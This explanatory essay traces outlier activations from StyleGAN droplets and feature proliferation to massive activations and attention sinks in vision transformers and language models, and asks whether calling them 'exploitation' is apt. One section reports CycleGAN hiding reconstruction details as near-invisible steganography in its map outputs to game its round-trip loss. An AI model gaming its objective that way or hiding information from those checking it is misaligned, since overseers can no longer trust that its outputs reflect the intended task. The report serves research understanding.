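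The evidence that demodulation causes the proliferation is less direct. Song and colleagues saw no significant proliferation in the original StyleGAN, whose instance normalization resets every map to its style's statistics. That fits their explanation, but they didn't train two otherwise identical networks with and without demodulation.

Their remedy works on trained networks. They first generate about 3,000 images and record the usual range of each map's average value. When a new image has a map whose average is more than two standard deviations from normal, they treat the map as risky and shrink it:

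new map = old map / (2 × number of standard deviations from normal)

If a feature map is four standard deviations from normal, Song and colleagues divide it by eight. They do this in the earliest layers, before the feature can spread.

The method had a better FID than truncation, the usual way of avoiding bad images. It scored 11.91 against truncation's 12.56 on StyleGAN2 faces, and 14.31 against 22.45 on StyleGAN3 faces. It also kept details that truncation removed, such as a pair of eyeglasses. However, it still removes some useful features, slightly alters good images, and takes about five times as long to generate a face as StyleGAN2 alone.

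These features resemble droplets in that unusually large values spread through the generator. But droplets are small spots that appear in nearly every image from the original StyleGAN, and the generator seems to depend on them. Feature proliferation involves whole maps with unusual averages, and it affects only some images and makes them worse. Shrinking those maps repairs the image, so the generator doesn't appear to depend on them.

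Nvidia's researchers nevertheless kept modulation and demodulation in StyleGAN3 (2021) and in StyleGAN-T (2023), which generates images from text. Pixel normalization wasn't an easy substitute. When Song and colleagues applied it to a trained StyleGAN2, even faces that had been good became unrealistic. But that network had never trained with pixel normalization, so the test is weak evidence about a generator that learns with it from the start.

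## Similar spikes in other networks and whether this is exploitation, 2017 to 2026

### A question on Reddit

When Podgorskiy posted the patch for trained StyleGANs on Reddit, a user called ogrisel asked why a network would try to "fool" instance normalization. The user wanted to know whether adversarial training was responsible, or whether other image networks with the same normalization, such as autoencoders, would make spikes too. Podgorskiy doubted that adversarial training had anything to do with it, but wasn't sure that spikes would occur outside StyleGAN's architecture.

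Similar spots have since turned up in autoencoders, which compress an image into a small grid of numbers called latents, then reconstruct the image from them. In *Movie Gen* (2024), researchers at Meta reported that their video autoencoder produced extreme latents at certain positions, which decoded into visible spots. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) describes small patches in an autoencoder's decoder with values orders of magnitude larger than those in the rest of the map. In *VIVAT* (2025), Novitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues found a droplet that grew stronger over several consecutive layers of their decoder.

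Autoencoders don't settle ogrisel's question, because many of them also train against a discriminator. Novitskiy and colleagues used a discriminator. The developer madebyollin, who keeps notes on the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, calls its decoder a conditional GAN.

The evidence from autoencoders about normalization is also mixed. *Movie Gen* cites 2024 work in which Karras and colleagues fixed a similar problem by removing group normalization, which computes its statistics over whole groups of maps. But Novitskiy and colleagues removed their droplet by adding a normalization layer that adjusts each position separately. They credit both the extra normalization and the interaction it allows between parts of the image.

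### Vision transformers

Transformers are a better test because most train without a discriminator. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of text. Each token is a vector with one number per channel, and its norm is the vector's magnitude. In the attention step, each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied networks that turn images into features for tasks such as classification. In the largest version of DINOv2, one of these networks, most tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37 percent had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They usually fell on patches that closely resembled their neighbors, such as plain background.

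To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers predicted a patch's position less accurately from high-norm tokens (23 percent) than from ordinary ones (42 percent). But they identified the subject of the whole image far more accurately from high-norm tokens, with 79 percent accuracy against 17 percent on a test with aircraft models. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

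They then retrained the networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The high-norm patches disappeared. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, rose only from 84.3 to 84.8 percent, but a method that uses the network's features to find objects in images improved from 35.3 to 55.4 percent on one dataset. The same method did slightly worse with registers than without them when it used features from another network, OpenCLIP.

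Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in OpenCLIP produced the high norms. They could move the high-norm tokens to any patch by editing those neurons' outputs. Setting the outputs to zero lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 percent, but moving them to an extra, untrained token left accuracy unchanged at 71.3 percent. The trained network therefore needs a high-norm token, but that token doesn't have to be an image patch.

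### Massive activations in language models

Language models have even more extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined LLaMA2-7B, which Meta trained to predict the next token of a text. For a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 values in a layer were far larger than the rest. The largest was about 2,000, or 10,000 times the median. These massive activations always occurred in the same two channels, on the first token and on the first period or line break.

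Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appeared. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, while zeroing four typical values did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their average over many texts, accuracy was 68.94 percent. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values being large, but not on their varying with the text. Setting StyleGAN's spikes to their average height would show whether they carry information specific to each face.

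The constancy also casts doubt on the idea that registers matter because they store information about the image. Sun, Chen and colleagues took a version of DINOv2 trained with registers and replaced every register's values with their averages over 10,000 images. The largest network still scored 87.0 percent on ImageNet. The classifiers show that a register can contain information about the image, but the network may not make much use of it.

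### Attention sinks

Massive activations are closely connected to attention sinks, tokens that receive most of the attention regardless of their meaning. Attention uses a normalization called softmax, which converts a score for each token into a weight:

weight = exp(score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

A token's attention weights always add up to one, so they can't all be zero. Suppose two tokens have exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, which give them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If a sink with an exponentiated score of 36 joins them, their weights fall to 0.075 and 0.025, and the sink gets 0.9. If the sink adds almost nothing to the output, it shrinks the total contribution of the other two tokens to a tenth while keeping their ratio. A droplet would do much the same to the rest of a feature map.

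*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that models had no sinks when their attention used a different function without normalization, and that they predicted text about as well as before. The sinks returned when the researchers put normalization back. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations also disappeared from GPT-2, a small language model, when they gave its attention layers an extra learned target separate from the text, and that performance stayed the same.

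These results answer both parts of ogrisel's question. Extreme values can develop without adversarial training, and they can develop with normalizations other than StyleGAN's.

### Outliers that rescale everything else

Most transformers also normalize each token before attention. A common method is RMSNorm, which divides a token's values by their root mean square across channels and multiplies each channel by a learned weight. Without the weights, RMSNorm is the same operation as ProGAN's pixel normalization.

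A very large channel therefore affects a token much as a spike affects a feature map. It raises the root mean square, so RMSNorm shrinks all the other channels.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that such outliers serve to rescale the other channels through normalization. They call this outlier-driven rescaling and cite the StyleGAN2 paper as a precedent. Besides massive activations, they studied channels that are large for nearly every token. In one model, the learned weight applied after normalization was close to 1 for most channels but as low as 0.004 for the outlier channel. The outlier thus sets the scale of the other channels but adds almost nothing to the normalized output itself.

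They also derived a limit on the size of a token after normalization. Let r be the outlier's share of the token's norm, and let ε be the outlier channel's learned weight relative to the largest weight. If the largest weight is 1, then:

root mean square after normalization ≤ √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

With r = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.14. A larger outlier lowers the limit further, so the network can control the strength of a token by changing the size of one channel.

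Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by training several versions of a language model with two billion parameters. Lower loss means better predictions.

| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 | – | Training failed |
| Normalization layers replaced by a function of each value alone | 73 | 2.216 |
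| Gates in attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gates in attention and after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

A gate multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the token, so the network can control the value's strength directly. When the network had gates, the outliers shrank and the loss improved slightly. Capping the outliers without a substitute made training worse or impossible. This is stronger evidence for the rescaling explanation than any experiment on StyleGAN, though Qiu and colleagues don't explain why networks need to rescale.

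### Are the outliers necessary?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, got a different result with a seven-billion-parameter model. Adding a second normalization at the end of each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.1 to 9.8. Replacing normalization with a function applied to each value separately reduced the largest activation to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. Qiu and colleagues had found that the same kind of replacement did serious damage.

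The learning rate may account for part of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate about 14 times higher, and their version without normalization failed at all but the lowest rate they tried. Even at that rate, its loss was poor, so other differences between the models probably matter too. A trained network can depend on its outliers even if another network could learn to do without them. Similarly, StyleGAN2 makes good faces without droplets, but that doesn't show that the original generator would work as well with its spikes removed.

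Outliers may also help with training, apart from any effect on the network's output. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that many tokens attend to the sink, so it accumulates large gradients. RMSNorm divides those gradients by the token's root mean square, so a massive activation weakens them and protects training. Instance normalization similarly divides gradients by a map's standard deviation, so a droplet could have weakened the gradients that reached StyleGAN's earlier layers. If that were the droplet's only use, removing it from a finished generator shouldn't matter much, but the corrupted faces without droplets suggest that removing it does matter.

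### Where the parallel with droplets holds and where it fails

In both StyleGAN and language models, one huge value can control the strength of the other values normalized with it. These extreme values tend to shrink or disappear when the architecture provides another way to control that strength, such as gates in language models or, on Nvidia's account, weight demodulation in StyleGAN2.

However, instance normalization works across the positions in one map, so the useful spike is a bright spot, while RMSNorm works across the channels of one token, so the useful spike is a large channel. A droplet resembles a high-norm token because it appears at the same position in every map, but a high-norm token can't scale down other tokens through RMSNorm and can affect them only through attention.

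This difference helps explain why pixel normalization removed the droplets in Tan, Wen and Yang's experiment, even though the nearly identical RMSNorm occurs alongside outliers in transformers. Under pixel normalization, a bright spot can't control other positions. A channel with large values still could, but it wouldn't look like a droplet.

The droplets were so visible because StyleGAN's style multiplies a whole map by one number, so it can't suppress a single spot without suppressing the face around it. A transformer can use an outlier and then suppress it, because RMSNorm has a separate weight for each channel. In language models, outliers mostly cause numerical problems. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), activations in Google's Gemma 3 grew too large for a common 16-bit number format and caused errors.

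The transformer results make Nvidia's hypothesis more plausible, because they show that ordinary training can produce and maintain outliers that rescale other values. They can't establish that StyleGAN's droplets rescaled values in this way.

### A generator that did cheat its loss

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective that was set while missing what its designers wanted. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, describe a clear case. CycleGAN trains two generators together. In their experiment, generator F turned aerial photographs into maps, and generator G turned maps back into photographs. Discriminators checked that the results looked realistic, and a further loss penalized any difference between an original and its reconstruction after a round trip:

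‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. The designers hoped this loss would make F draw a map that matched the photograph's contents. But many photographs fit the same map, so an ordinary map can't contain enough information to restore every detail.

Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions contained details that weren't visible in the maps. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof perfectly, although the roof was plain gray on the map. They found that F, the network that turned photos into maps, had encoded the missing details as faint, fine-grained variations in the map's colors. Noise of only about 3 levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did JPEG compression.

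Chu and colleagues write that the model "learns to 'cheat'" to achieve its low loss, and they explain how ordinary training could produce this. Minimizing the round-trip loss is much like searching for an adversarial example, a tiny change to an input that makes a network give a chosen output. F learns to make such changes, and G learns to respond to them. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map so that the extra information could be stored there instead.

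StyleGAN's case is different because training got around a restriction in the architecture, while the loss remained a fair guide to what Nvidia wanted. The discriminator was supposed to reward realistic faces, so a visible blob should have lowered the score. Every map still left normalization with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, as the formula requires, but if Nvidia's hypothesis is right, differences in strength survived.

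It is less clear whether getting around the normalization defeated the designers' purpose. They used normalization so that each style would control only one convolution. It also erased the relative strength of features, a side effect that Karras and colleagues later treated as a flaw. The generator compensated for a bad design by restoring useful information, so "workaround" describes the droplets better than "specification gaming".

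### "Exploit" and "intentionally"

Words such as "exploit" are useful when they lead to predictions. If a spike serves a function, removing it should hurt the trained network, training should rebuild it, and giving the network another way to perform that function should make the spike disappear. None of this should happen, except by coincidence, if the spike is only a blemish.

In transformers, there is evidence for all three. Zeroing massive activations ruins a language model, and gates or extra attention targets reduce or remove them. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, removed the largest activation from a small language model and found that further training rebuilt it. Attention sinks are similarly persistent. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, identified three components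 that together produce the sink in GPT-2, but architectures missing any one of the three still form sinks.

The argument against calling this exploitation is that the word suggests a purpose, which gradient descent doesn't need. Chance can determine where the outliers appear. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of one model that differed only in their random seed, and the three largest channels were different in every run. Within a run, the largest channels emerged early and stayed the same. Outliers can therefore begin by accident and still become useful, as the droplets may have done.

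Words that suggest purpose can also mislead researchers about what to look for. "Sneaking" and "smuggling" imply that a spike carries a message, but Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations work just as well when they are replaced with constants. A similar argument arose over Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, whose encoder produces a bright spot. One critic claimed that the autoencoder was "smuggling global information about the image through a few pixels". The writer Ethan Smith replied that its latents were unusual because its designers had deliberately favored exact reconstruction.

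The prediction about rebuilding is the least explored of the three for StyleGAN. Retraining the network with AdaIN and a penalty on very large values could test it. If the spike is a workaround, the generator should make wider, fainter spots to get the same effect, or the faces should get worse. If the droplets are only blemishes, the penalty should remove them without making the faces worse.
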